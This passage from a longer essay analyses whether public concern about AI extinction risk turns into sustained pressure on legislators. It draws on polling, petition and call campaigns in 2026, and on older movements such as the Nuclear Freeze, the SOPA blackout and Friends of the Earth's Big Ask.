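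The calls could still have helped. Blackburn changed her mind within a day, while groups of all kinds were urging her to, and she might well have asked her staff what callers were saying. Nobody outside her office seems to know how many Tennesseans rang between 29 and 30 June, or what they asked for. Without that information, it is reasonable to give the calls a small share of the credit and the governors, attorneys general and Blackburn's own constituents in the music business a larger one.

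The callers also had an easier task than people who write in support of a superintelligence ban. They were asking senators to leave state laws alone and could win by making four Republicans nervous, whereas supporters of the ban have to get a new law passed.

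## Whether public alarm turns into action, and how long it lasts

Campaigners against the freeze on state AI laws had to keep people interested for only a couple of months, but supporters of a superintelligence ban may need people to keep calling legislators for years. Most Americans tell pollsters they want limits on AI, but pollsters rarely measure how many care enough to act.

### Agreeing and caring

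In 1990 the political psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that most people who give a pollster an opinion on an issue think little about it afterwards. A minority, which he called the issue public, cares enough to follow the issue and act on it. He counted people as members if they chose the top answer, usually "extremely important", when asked how important the issue was to them personally. Their opinions change less over time, and they are more likely to know where candidates stand and to vote accordingly. Most people belong to only a few issue publics.

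An issue public can grow, but usually slowly. In Krosnick's surveys, the American issue public for climate change grew from 9 percent of adults in 1997 to 25 percent in 2020. Throughout that period, most Americans believed the world was warming.

A minority that feels strongly about an issue can also be more active than the majority on the other side. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied why Congress didn't require permits for guns when most Americans wanted it to. Opponents of permits were much more likely than supporters to have written a letter or given money.

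Krosnick and his colleagues later found that people come to care about an issue because it affects their own interests, affects a group they identify with, or touches a value they hold. Self-interest seems to account for little of the concern about AI so far. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, an October 2025 study for the website Clearer Thinking, reports that 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4 percent worried more for themselves than for society. Few people seem to think of AI as a danger to them in particular, even though extinction would affect everybody.

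### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls in a 1972 essay about the environment. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

1. Experts and interest groups are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed the problem.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People learn what a solution would cost, including what they would have to give up themselves.
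4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, and some other problem reaches the second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it did before the cycle began, and any agencies or laws created along the way may survive.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people don't suffer from it day to day, if its causes benefit many people or a powerful few, and if it stops being exciting. The risk of extinction from AI fully meets the first condition, because nobody has suffered from it yet, and meets the second fairly well. In an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, though 57 percent said it was bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). But Downs also expected interest in pollution to fade slowly,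 partly because people could blame it on a small number of companies, as they can with AI.

Interest in AI extinction has already faded once. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, according to data from Trippenbach and colleagues. However, Downs didn't say how long each stage should last, and a new incident can restart the cycle. His theory is therefore hard to disprove and of little use for predicting when supporters will stop calling.

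Psychologists have a related idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people who become more worried about one thing worry less about others. Elke Weber, who did much to popularise it, drew on research with Argentine farmers. When the farmers considered a forecast of bad weather, they became less worried about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed.

Weber, Matthew Sisco and colleagues used the Covid-19 pandemic as a much larger test. They found in 2023 that people gave less attention to climate change when they gave more to Covid, but people who were more worried about Covid weren't less worried about climate change. So people's attention may be more limited than their worry. A war or a recession could stop someone from calling their senator about AI even if they would still tell a pollster they were just as worried about it.

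Frightened people may also do nothing because they think nothing they do will help. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who feel threatened consider whether a remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that somebody is exaggerating.

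Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages generally change people's attitudes and behaviour. The messages worked better when they told people what to do and that it would help, but they didn't backfire when they left this out. Most of the research concerned health, where a person who stops smoking protects themselves whatever anyone else does. Someone who phones Congress also has to believe that enough other people will phone and that the member will listen.

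Many people probably don't believe they can affect what happens with AI. Trippenbach and colleagues write that respondents in Seismic's research described technological change as something that happens to them. The Pew Research Center found that a majority of Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives. A campaign could tell supporters that a few dozen callers per legislator influenced votes in Michigan, though it can't honestly promise that one call will change the law. It could also tell supporters what each office said, so that they have a reason to call again.

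### How many people support limits

In a September 2026 Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, over 1,300 likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar proposal by 68 percent to 25 percent. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans.

Data for Progress is a progressive firm, and the result probably overstates support for the bill. According to Common Dreams, the question covered a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams doesn't mention any argument against them. If respondents had first heard that a pause could help China overtake the United States, some, especially Republicans, would presumably have answered differently.

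The results came out on 9 September, the day after Coxon announced his resignation. Most or all of the interviews must have taken place before then, so his warning can't explain why support was so high.

Voters look less enthusiastic about a ban when they can choose something milder. *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 survey in which the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices. They preferred required safety standards to an outright ban by 66 percent to 21, but preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17. These results don't contradict Data for Progress, because someone can support a ban and still like standards better. A member of Congress could therefore vote against the ban, support standards, and be on the side of most voters.

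That remained true after the warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Virginia candidate's article in The New Republic reports that 75 to 83 percent of voters in the competitive House districts polled that spring supported a new federal agency to monitor AI.

Very few supporters have acted, whatever the exact level of support. If 68 percent of American adults agreed with the proposal, that would be about 180 million people. Even if ControlAI's 30,000 senders were all American, there would be one sender for every 6,000 supporters.

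### Whether concern about losing control has halved

People who doubt that warnings about extinction work have cited a Seismic Foundation figure that supposedly shows concern about losing control of AI falling from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years. If that were right, concern would have fallen by nearly half just as campaigners were talking about extinction more than ever.

The claimed fall of nearly half from 67 percent isn't reliable evidence of a trend. Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, and one survey can't show a decline. The 67 percent would have to come from an earlier poll, probably somebody else's, and people repeat the claim without giving the wording of either question. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, doesn't include the fall among the key findings, though it would have made an obvious headline.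 Four months later, Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 percent, citing Seismic's report among their sources.

Different questions can easily produce a gap that large. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85 percent of Americans were concerned in the summer of 2025, including 27 percent who were only "somewhat" concerned. Without that group the total would be 58 percent, and counting only the "extremely concerned" would make it 31 percent. Someone comparing polls carelessly could cite this one as evidence of either near-universal alarm or general calm.

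Surveys that repeat the same question mostly show concern rising or staying level. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, found that more Americans worried about AI's effects in their daily lives in 2025 than in 2023. Longterm Wiki cites a YouGov poll in which 43 percent were concerned that AI would cause human extinction, up from 37 percent in March 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

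Other measures have hardly changed. TechSpot reports that Pew found 52 percent of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37 percent in 2021. But Pew had already found 52 percent in 2023, so the increase came between 2021 and 2023. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026, still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

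### How high AI ranks

AI ranks much lower when people have to say what matters most. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. In 2025 about 1 percent or fewer named anything to do with advancing technology. In Seismic's five-country survey that summer, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Emerson College Polling asked likely voters for their top issue on 19 and 20 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Threats to democracy was the choice of 28 percent, the economy of 27 percent, immigration of 16 percent and healthcare of 13 percent, which left 16 percent for every other subject (*Opposition to data centers growing*, 2026).

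AI still ranked low among voters' concerns after the warnings. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that respondents to an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In CBS News's exit poll (2026), voters choosing their most important issue from a list put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

These questions understate AI's importance to some voters, because each person can choose only one answer. Between June and July, the share naming democracy in Emerson's polls rose by 10 points and the share naming the economy fell by 11, but the voters who switched hadn't necessarily stopped worrying about prices. Such polls also can't test the idea of a finite pool of worry, because the answers have to add up to 100 percent, so one issue's share can rise only if others fall.

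More voters pick AI when they can give several answers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. It also reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby. This suggests that the opposition isn't only about electricity bills, but disliking a local project may also make people think worse of AI.

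None of these polls measures the issue public for extinction risk. A pollster could do that by asking people how important the risk is to them personally and whether they have contacted an official about it in the past year. If 2 percent of adults said it was extremely important, an average House district would have about 12,000 such people, plenty to keep an office's phones busy if a campaign could find them.

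### What changed after the insiders' warnings

The warnings of September 2026 were an unusually good test of whether alarm leads to action. They came from people inside the AI companies and got enormous attention in Washington, and frightened voters already had a proposal they could ask their legislators to support. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent, though he said the risk from present models was low.

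Afterwards, pollsters found plenty of concern, but how much depended on the question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports one poll from the week after Coxon's announcement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of the month, and Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll from early October. The table compares them with the ABC poll:

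| Reported by | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | Mid-September | There is a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two thirds |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 30 September | They are concerned about a threat to human survival | 73% |
| Bull | 8 October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Pulse of NH | October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

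In the ABC poll, one in three Americans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, but more saw a high risk of each of the other harms reported, including AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent) and eliminating many jobs (65 percent). Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

No pollster seems to have published results for the same question about extinction from both August and October, so these polls can't show how much the warnings changed people's minds. The Quinnipiac series shows that opinion was already getting worse before the warnings.

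In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans, which is a bad sign for campaigners who want to keep the issue out of party politics. A year earlier, the Clearer Thinking study had found no significant link between people's politics and their overall concern about AI. The two used different questions and samples, so they don't prove that the parties are moving apart, but a growing gap would be unsurprising after a month in which Sanders called for a ban and Trump dismissed the warnings.

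### Petitions, calls and town halls

Some people acted immediately. Courtney wrote of being "horrified to read today" about the warnings at the start of the Resistbot letter that had 645 signatures by mid-September. Another user, Michael, wrote *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* the same day, 10 September, and it reached at least 271 signatures. On 26 October a group called Action Now posted *No More Blank Checks for AI* on Resistbot, and it had 86 signatures before the day was over.

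Those three numbers don't establish a decline. The 86 signatures came in less than a day, while the other letters had longer to collect theirs. Supporters can also pay Resistbot about $10 to text a letter to 160 more people, so a count depends partly on whether supporters pay. Three letters on one service also provide very little evidence of how many people wrote to Congress altogether.

The request had changed by the October letter. Action Now asked for a moratorium on new data centres as well as the superintelligence ban, and mentioned electric bills, water supplies and entry-level jobs before systems that humans can't control. The ban was now one item on a longer list of complaints about AI companies.

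5 Calls made a similar choice. Besides the Kill Switch Act script that ControlAI wrote, it published its own, *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, which lets callers pick one to three of six requests, including support for the ban, limits on data centres' use of land, water and energy, and hearings on AI systems that escaped their safeguards. Both scripts were among the dozen, out of 52, that the site displayed most prominently. This probably brought the subject to people who were using the site to call Congress about elections or food stamps and would never have visited an AI safety website.

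Food & Water Watch, by contrast, put extinction first. Its form letter to Congress quotes Hubinger's estimate near the top. After Sanders and Casar introduced their bills in late September, the group updated its request in *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition that the liberal website Daily Kos also circulated. Established groups like this could matter more than the initial alarm, because their members are used to contacting Congress and the groups can email them again in March, when newspapers are covering other stories. But these groups can also drop AI when another cause looks more urgent.

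There is no public count of the calls and emails Congress received about AI that autumn. Neither chamber publishes counts of its mail by subject, and none of these groups' action pages gives a total for calls or emails sent. Individual offices know their own numbers but have little reason to release them.

The best counts come from campaigns to stop a specific measure that Congress was about to decide on. In late 2025, Republicans considered adding a ban on state AI laws to a defence spending bill that Congress had to pass. The progressive group Demand Progress organised more than 250 groups against the proposal and says its campaign produced over 61,000 petition actions, slightly fewer than Common Cause counted in a similar fight earlier that year. The superintelligence ban had no vote scheduled, so even frightened people could easily put off calling.

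The evidence from town halls is anecdotal. AI dominated the Virginia candidate's meeting in September, after the warnings, but voters had been asking him about AI since the previous December, so Coxon can't have caused all of their interest. Nobody has published a count of questions at a large sample of town halls before and after 8 September.

### After the election

Politicians stayed interested after the election. Sanders was still warning the Senate about AI in December, almost three months after Coxon resigned, which is longer than most news stories last. But their interest doesn't show that ordinary people were still calling, because politicians have staff to follow an issue and careers to build on it.

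News and search data would help, but nobody seems to have published an analysis covering all of August to December. The data would also be hard to interpret, because the White House accord, the talks with China and the midterms all gave people new reasons to read about AI. A steady level of searches might reflect several short bursts of interest rather than one that lasted.

Downs would probably place the United States in the third stage of his cycle by the end of 2026. Politicians had moved from debating whether to be alarmed to debating what a pause would cost and whether China would also pause. If he was right, public interest should fall next, unless another incident revives it.

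ControlAI, 5 Calls and Resistbot could find out whether public alarm has led to lasting action. Each could publish how many people contacted Congress about AI each week from August onwards, and how many of those who first did so in September did it again in December. If only a few percent did, campaigners would have gained little more than a large list of names. If a quarter did, as with M+R's new donors, there would be about 2,500 people worth training for every 10,000 who first contacted Congress in September.

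## What other grassroots movements show about lasting engagement

AI campaigns are too young to show how many people will keep contacting legislators for years, but older movements have had time to succeed or fade. The Nuclear Freeze movement of the early 1980s is the closest parallel, because it also asked ordinary people to act on a danger to human survival. The protest against two American copyright bills in January 2012 peaked in a single day, while the Big Ask, the British campaign for a climate law, lasted three and a half years. Citizens' Climate Lobby and the American gun-rights movement are useful examples mainly because their supporters stayed involved.

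### The Nuclear Freeze

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began drafting the Freeze proposal in December 1979. Peace groups already wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. AI campaigners who ask for a global treaty are answering much the same objection about China.

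Forsberg helped draw up a plan for 1980 to 1984. Organisers would first win over peace groups, then large interest groups and the wider public, and only then take the issue into elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts didn't wait for those stages and put a freeze resolution on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted.

Volunteers worked mostly in their own communities, handing out leaflets, collecting signatures, and bringing resolutions to town meetings, city councils and organisations they belonged to. The organisers turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and opened the national office in St. Louis because they wanted to look mainstream. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three quarters of congressional districts. PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in spring 2026, so it could have had a group in at most 7 percent of districts.

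In March 1982, 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered a nuclear weapons freeze voted for it. On 12 June, nearly a million people gathered in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. Campaigners delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. In the autumn, freeze referendums appeared on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together had about a third of the country's voters. The freeze won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places.

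Voting in a referendum takes very little effort for a supporter who is already at the polling station, and signing a petition takes even less. The Freeze got such large numbers partly by giving most people something small to do in a place they already went. A much smaller group collected the signatures and ran the meetings, so the Freeze used both mobilising and organising, as Han's most active chapters did.

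Reagan's administration took the Freeze campaign seriously enough to set up a group of officials from several departments and the CIA to oppose it. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, though the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. The accusation doesn't seem to have hurt the Freeze with the public. Support averaged 72 percent across five polls in 1983, with 20 percent against, almost the same as in 1982. If opponents call AI campaigns foreign or billionaire-funded operations, voters may care just as little.

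### What Congress did

The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 votes to 149 (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). The debate had taken 42 hours over six days, much of it about whether the resolution would bind the president, which it would not. It asked Reagan to negotiate a mutual and verifiable freeze with the Soviet Union, and its opponents added an amendment that would revoke the freeze unless arms reductions followed within a "reasonable" period. Mackay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution* (July 1983), called the measure more political than substantive.

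Both sides claimed victory, according to Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't*. Reagan welcomed the amendment in a statement the next day (Reagan Library, 1983). The Senate's Republican majority then defeated a similar resolution.

On 24 May the House voted 239 to 186 to pay for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). With 435 members, at least 80 or so must have voted for both the freeze and the missile within three weeks. The two votes could be consistent, since Reagan argued that the Soviet Union would agree to cuts only if it faced an American build-up. But a member could evidently please constituents who wanted a freeze and still fund weapons those constituents wanted to stop.

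Something similar could happen in the new Congress. A non-binding resolution on superintelligence would be far easier to pass than the Sanders and Casar bill, and about as popular. Constituents could also ask their members about binding measures and budgets.

Press coverage of the nuclear freeze campaign dropped quickly after 1983. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated one. By 1987 the campaign had lost most of its momentum, and it merged with an older group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, to form Peace Action.

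Wittner nevertheless considers the nuclear freeze campaign a success. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." The following year he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, met leaders of the Western peace movement and credited them with shaping his thinking. By the early 1990s, Wittner writes, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons.

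This is plausible, but much of it depends on Gorbachev, whose rise had little to do with American voters. In *How to Save the World*, the political scientist David Meyer argues more cautiously that pressure from the movement pushed Reagan back to arms control, which gave Gorbachev room to continue his reforms. Meyer also warns that officials rarely admit giving in to protesters, so their memoirs are poor evidence either way. If he and Wittner are right, the Freeze got most of its results after most of its supporters had stopped campaigning. AI campaigners who expect superintelligence within a decade can't count on having that long to wait for results.

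### Why the Freeze faded

Downs' issue-attention cycle seems to describe the Freeze well, but Meyer thinks fatigue explains too little. In his account, experts normally control nuclear policy, and most are content as long as they feel heard. When one group of experts starts losing badly, it turns to the public for help. People stop marching once the government appears to have the problem under control, even if it has changed little. After Reagan softened his language and returned to negotiations, a freeze seemed less urgent. Meanwhile, the military budget kept growing, and NATO put new missiles in Europe.

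Polling fits this account. According to a master's thesis by Powell, support for a freeze was as high in 1983 as in 1982, but expectation of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when 100 million people watched *The Day After*. Americans apparently still wanted a freeze but had become less frightened. That would also happen if they had got used to the danger, so the polls can't rule out fatigue.

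Comparisons over longer periods give Meyer more support. Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, points out that American nuclear policy stayed relatively stable for four decades while protest against it rose and fell widely. The size of the danger therefore can't explain when people act. The campaign against nuclear testing won the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which stopped tests in the atmosphere. The number of tests then went up because the United States and the Soviet Union moved them underground, but the treaty had removed the fallout that alarmed people and much of their reason to protest.

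Meyer's theory implies that a modest concession could do AI campaigns more harm than a defeat. The voluntary accord that company heads signed with Trump in September might reassure people who would otherwise have phoned their legislators. The AI Kill Switch Act might do the same if it passed, though campaigners could hardly oppose it for that reason. Meyer advises campaigners to claim modest results as victories, keep their organisations alive through the years when few people are interested, and expect to try far more often than they succeed.

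In *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994), the sociologist Robert Kleidman puts more weight on how activists organised. Kleidman, who had been active in the Freeze, compared it with two earlier peace campaigns. Established peace groups set up a separate organisation for each campaign, partly because they weren't equipped to take in a rush of volunteers. The new organisations then struggled to keep those volunteers after political setbacks.

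Kleidman also looked at paid staff, whom critics often blame for making volunteers passive. He argues that staff can discourage, replace or help volunteers, and that most organisations see a mix of these effects. ControlAI's advisers replace volunteers when they brief MPs themselves, but help volunteers by setting up local groups. A campaign whose staff only replaced volunteers might do well until its money ran out.

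The political scientist Heaney describes the mass movement against nuclear weapons as mostly in abeyance since the end of the Cold War. A couple of dozen people seem to have joined a 2023 march to a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, even though *Oppenheimer* had just been released and the world still had about 12,000 nuclear weapons.

### One day against SOPA and PIPA

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate counterpart, the Protect IP Act (PIPA), were meant to stop copyright infringement online, and critics said they would lead to censorship. On 18 January 2012, six days before a scheduled Senate vote, the English-language Wikipedia replaced its articles with a protest notice for 24 hours. Thousands of other sites joined in. Google kept its search engine running but asked users to sign a petition.

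CBS News reported that 8 million people used Wikipedia's notice to look up contact details for their members of Congress. Techdirt's *8 Million People Looked Up Their Elected Officials' Contact Info* (2012) noted that it wasn't clear how many then called, though Senate staff said their phones were ringing non-stop. The organisers counted 100,000 phone calls and 3 million emails, according to IP-Watch's *SOPA blackout was biggest online protest in history, backers say* (2012).

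If all 100,000 calls had come from people who used Wikipedia's tool, one in 80 of those users would have phoned. That is close to the response rate for an ordinary advocacy email, but from an audience thousands of times larger than most campaigns have. The real share could be lower, because Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) reports a campaign group's claim that more than 30,000 Craigslist users also called. It could also be higher, because organisers could not count people who dialled the number themselves.

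The totals for emails are even rougher. CBS News reported 350,000 emails from two of the protest's websites, about a ninth of the organisers' figure for the whole protest. 100,000 calls in a day would average about 190 per member of Congress, roughly equal to the smallest group of calls in Michigan scaled up to a House district.

Congress reacted almost immediately. The day before the blackout, 80 members were on record for the bills and 31 against. The day after, 65 were for and 101 against. These figures come from a count by the news organisation ProPublica, cited by the digital rights group EFF, which took part in the protest. By that evening the count was 63 to 122, the software developer Peter Thoeny (2012) noted on his blog. He also reproduced an email in which the organisers announced that both votes were off.

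The protest seems to have worked mostly on members who hadn't taken a side, since the number of opponents rose by 91 while the number of supporters fell by only 17. Some supporters changed their minds, including seven senators who had cosponsored PIPA. But a member who has been silent can come out against a bill without embarrassment after seeing hundreds of thousands of angry people, and most members of Congress are still fairly quiet about AI extinction risk.

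Opponents of the bills also had advantages that AI campaigns lack. They wanted Congress to do nothing, they knew when the vote was, and they had support from members of both parties (67 of the 122 members opposed were Republicans). Most importantly, some of the world's most popular websites recruited people for them. Google now develops frontier AI and is unlikely to use its home page to ask people to support a ban on superintelligence.

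Nobody had to stay involved for more than a few weeks, and most people probably didn't. That was enough to block a measure, as it was in the fight over state AI laws.

### Three and a half years of the Big Ask

In May 2005, Friends of the Earth, which already had about 185 local groups, launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would make Britain cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 3 percent a year. The group had written a two-page draft bill, and its supporters asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition, calling for such a bill. The group left out how Britain should make the cuts so that MPs who disagreed about nuclear power could all sign.

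*Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, by Neil Carter and Mike Childs, is the fullest account. Carter is a political scientist, but Childs helped run the campaign, so the article may be more favorable to it than an outsider's would have been. The campaign originally aimed to sign up 15,000 people by the end of 2007. By May 2006, 100,000 people had sent their MP a postcard, and by that November 130,000 had asked their MP to back the bill.

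Campaigners thought that about 200 postcards were usually enough to get an MP to sign, so local groups spread their efforts across constituencies instead of collecting postcards wherever it was easiest. In the autumn of 2006, constituents personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs. By November, 412 MPs had signed, including a majority in every party.

The Big Ask's 130,000 people come to about 200 per MP. ControlAI's British supporters had sent about 15 emails per MP when lgonza and a co-author evaluated the campaign. ControlAI has roughly 50,000 British subscribers, and if the usual 2 percent responded each time, it would need about 130 requests to match the Big Ask. Volunteers might reach that number faster by offering people postcards and pens at a stall outside a supermarket.

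The rule of 200 postcards is only the campaigners' impression, though. More than 200 MPs had signed by 13 July 2005, seven weeks after the launch, when few of them could have received 200 postcards. These early signatories presumably already agreed.

Party politics also helped a great deal. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, chose the environment as a way to change his party's image. Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor and a hopeful for prime minister, then invited environmental groups to Downing Street and encouraged them to mobilise the public, because this would make it easier for the government to act. On 1 September 2006 Cameron appeared with the head of Friends of the Earth to call for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed it the same day. David Miliband, the environment secretary, had been unconvinced, but he said privately that Labour couldn't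 be the only party against it. Within six weeks he promised legislation.

Friends of the Earth spent another two years trying to strengthen the bill. It won a target of cutting emissions 80 percent by 2050 and the inclusion of aviation and shipping, but ministers refused to accept binding annual targets. MPs passed the final version by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008. By then more than 200,000 people had emailed, written to or visited their MP, according to Friends of the Earth Europe's *World's first climate law is a victory for people power* (2008). Friends of the Earth's *The Big Ask* puts the number at nearly 200,000. An interview published by the Energy Institute says tens of thousands met their MP face to face, though that includes people from the wider coalition.

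The campaign kept supporters busy by giving them something new to do at each stage. They sent postcards for the motion, then lobbied MPs in person before the government set out its plans, then recorded video messages while the bill was in draft. Each new request also had a result people could see, because the list of MPs who had signed was public. The number of local groups rose to about 224.

Friends of the Earth then lost much of the momentum. According to Carter and Childs, it never found another campaign as attractive to its new recruits. The Big Ask had taken nearly all the money, and staff who worked on food, farming and wildlife wanted it back. The organisation moved on to rainforests and the food chain, and dropped a slogan that people had learned to recognise. The financial crisis pushed the environment down the list of public concerns at about the same time, so a better follow-up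 might have struggled too.

ControlAI and PauseAI work only on AI, so they wouldn't have the same argument about priorities. They would still need to give people something else to do after a bill passed. Climate groups can still bring people to Westminster. According to WWF, about 5,000 people met 200 MPs at a mass lobby the year after the 2024 election, or roughly 25 people per MP.

### Volunteers who stay

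Citizens' Climate Lobby, the American group that PauseAI organisers hold up as a model, has kept volunteers lobbying for years without a major federal win, which suggests that people will stay even when they aren't winning. Having colleagues, a role and a legislator's aide who knows their name gives volunteers reasons to come to the next meeting even if the bill has stalled.

The same record also shows that a group can keep its members and still not get its law passed, which should worry AI campaigners. People who are content to lobby for a decade may not be the best at forcing a quick decision. An AI campaign that copied Citizens' Climate Lobby would need to track how many legislators changed their position, as well as how many volunteers came back.

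Gun politics is the clearest American case of a committed minority outlasting a majority. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe has studied the National Rifle Association (NRA), and Kristin Goss has studied the movement for gun control. Many gun owners see owning a gun as part of who they are, and the NRA's side can draw on that identity. Supporters of stricter laws are more numerous but less engaged, which matches what Schuman and Presser found about letters and donations in the 1970s.

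Identity helps keep people engaged because it doesn't depend on the news. A gun owner can take any proposal for new restrictions personally, whether or not there has been a shooting that month. Someone who is afraid of superintelligence has no comparable identity to remind them of the issue, and will probably meet few people in an ordinary week who share the fear. People in the AI safety field do have such an identity, which may be one reason they turn up so reliably, but most voters will never join the field.

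The Freeze got round this problem by drawing on identities people already had. Nearly every major American religious body endorsed it, apart from fundamentalist denominations, and so did 25 national unions and associations of nurses, teachers and school administrators. Many of these had never taken a position on defence before. Their members could support the Freeze as Catholics or nurses, at meetings they would have attended anyway. Max Blair is trying the same thing on a tiny scale in Pittsburgh, with the League of Women Voters and the musicians' union.

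### Which conditions AI campaigns have

The three campaigns with the best counts differ in what they could offer supporters. The last column shows where AI campaigns stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Nuclear Freeze | SOPA and PIPA | Big Ask | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named measure | Non-binding resolution | Two bills to stop | One bill to pass | Several competing bills |
| Deadline | Referendums in autumn 1982 | Senate vote in six days | Government's plans for the year, November 2006 | No vote scheduled on a ban |
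| Local groups | In three quarters of House districts | Little role | About 185, rising to 224 | About 30 for PauseAI US |
| Shared identity | Churches, unions, professions | Loose, among internet users | Existing environmentalists | Strong only inside the field |
| Visible small wins | Town and state votes | Members switching within hours | MPs signing a motion | British signatories, a new House caucus |

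A named bill and a deadline seem to matter most for getting many people to act at once, while local groups and a shared identity seem to matter more for keeping them involved. SOPA's opponents had a bill and a deadline and won in a day, while Citizens' Climate Lobby has local volunteers and hasn't won. The Big Ask had all four to some degree, and it is the only one of the five campaigns in which sustained pressure from constituents led directly to the law they had asked for.

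The two clear legislative wins also had support in more than one party. The Freeze divided Congress much more by party; in the Illinois delegation, for instance, only one member broke with their party. Meyer thinks party division is a bigger problem now, because support from one party tends to produce opposition from the other. The Kill Switch Act has a Republican sponsor, unlike the superintelligence bans. Meyer also doubts that a Nobel laureate's endorsement carries as much weight as it did in the early 1960s, which matters to campaigns that rely on Geoffrey Hinton.

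The strongest point of AI campaigns is that they have named bills to support, though they may have too many. A supporter in December 2026 could have asked for a kill switch, a licensing regulator, a ban or a halt to all frontier development, and a legislator's office would have counted each request separately. Friends of the Earth, by contrast, kept to one request for 18 months.

Campaigners can create their own deadlines if Congress doesn't set any. The Freeze used local ballots, which gave volunteers a date to work towards and a result within months. Most of those votes had no legal effect on nuclear weapons, but they showed members of Congress how their own districts felt. An AI campaign could put an advisory question about superintelligence on local ballots, as opponents of data centres did with their measures.

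Small wins are harder to judge. A list of MPs who have signed shows supporters that their messages are having an effect, but if Meyer is right, a win that looks like a solution may lead them to stop campaigning. Which of these happens may depend on whether the campaign has already told people what comes next. When the government published a weak bill, Friends of the Earth immediately asked supporters to help strengthen it. It had no equally good next step to offer them once the Act passed.

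### How famous cases mislead

People remember these movements because they became large. Thousands of others never got beyond a few dozen members, and some of them must also have had a named bill, a deadline and dedicated local volunteers. A comparison of five well-known movements can't show how often those conditions lead to success. The evaluation that compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns has the same weakness.

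Friends of the Earth had used similar methods before the Big Ask, when it asked its local groups to press MPs for laws on home energy, road traffic and cold homes. Carter and Childs describe those campaigns as much less successful. The organisation learned from them to ask for a government bill instead of one from an individual MP, and for annual targets instead of one distant target. But the earlier campaigns also took place when no party leader was trying to change his image.

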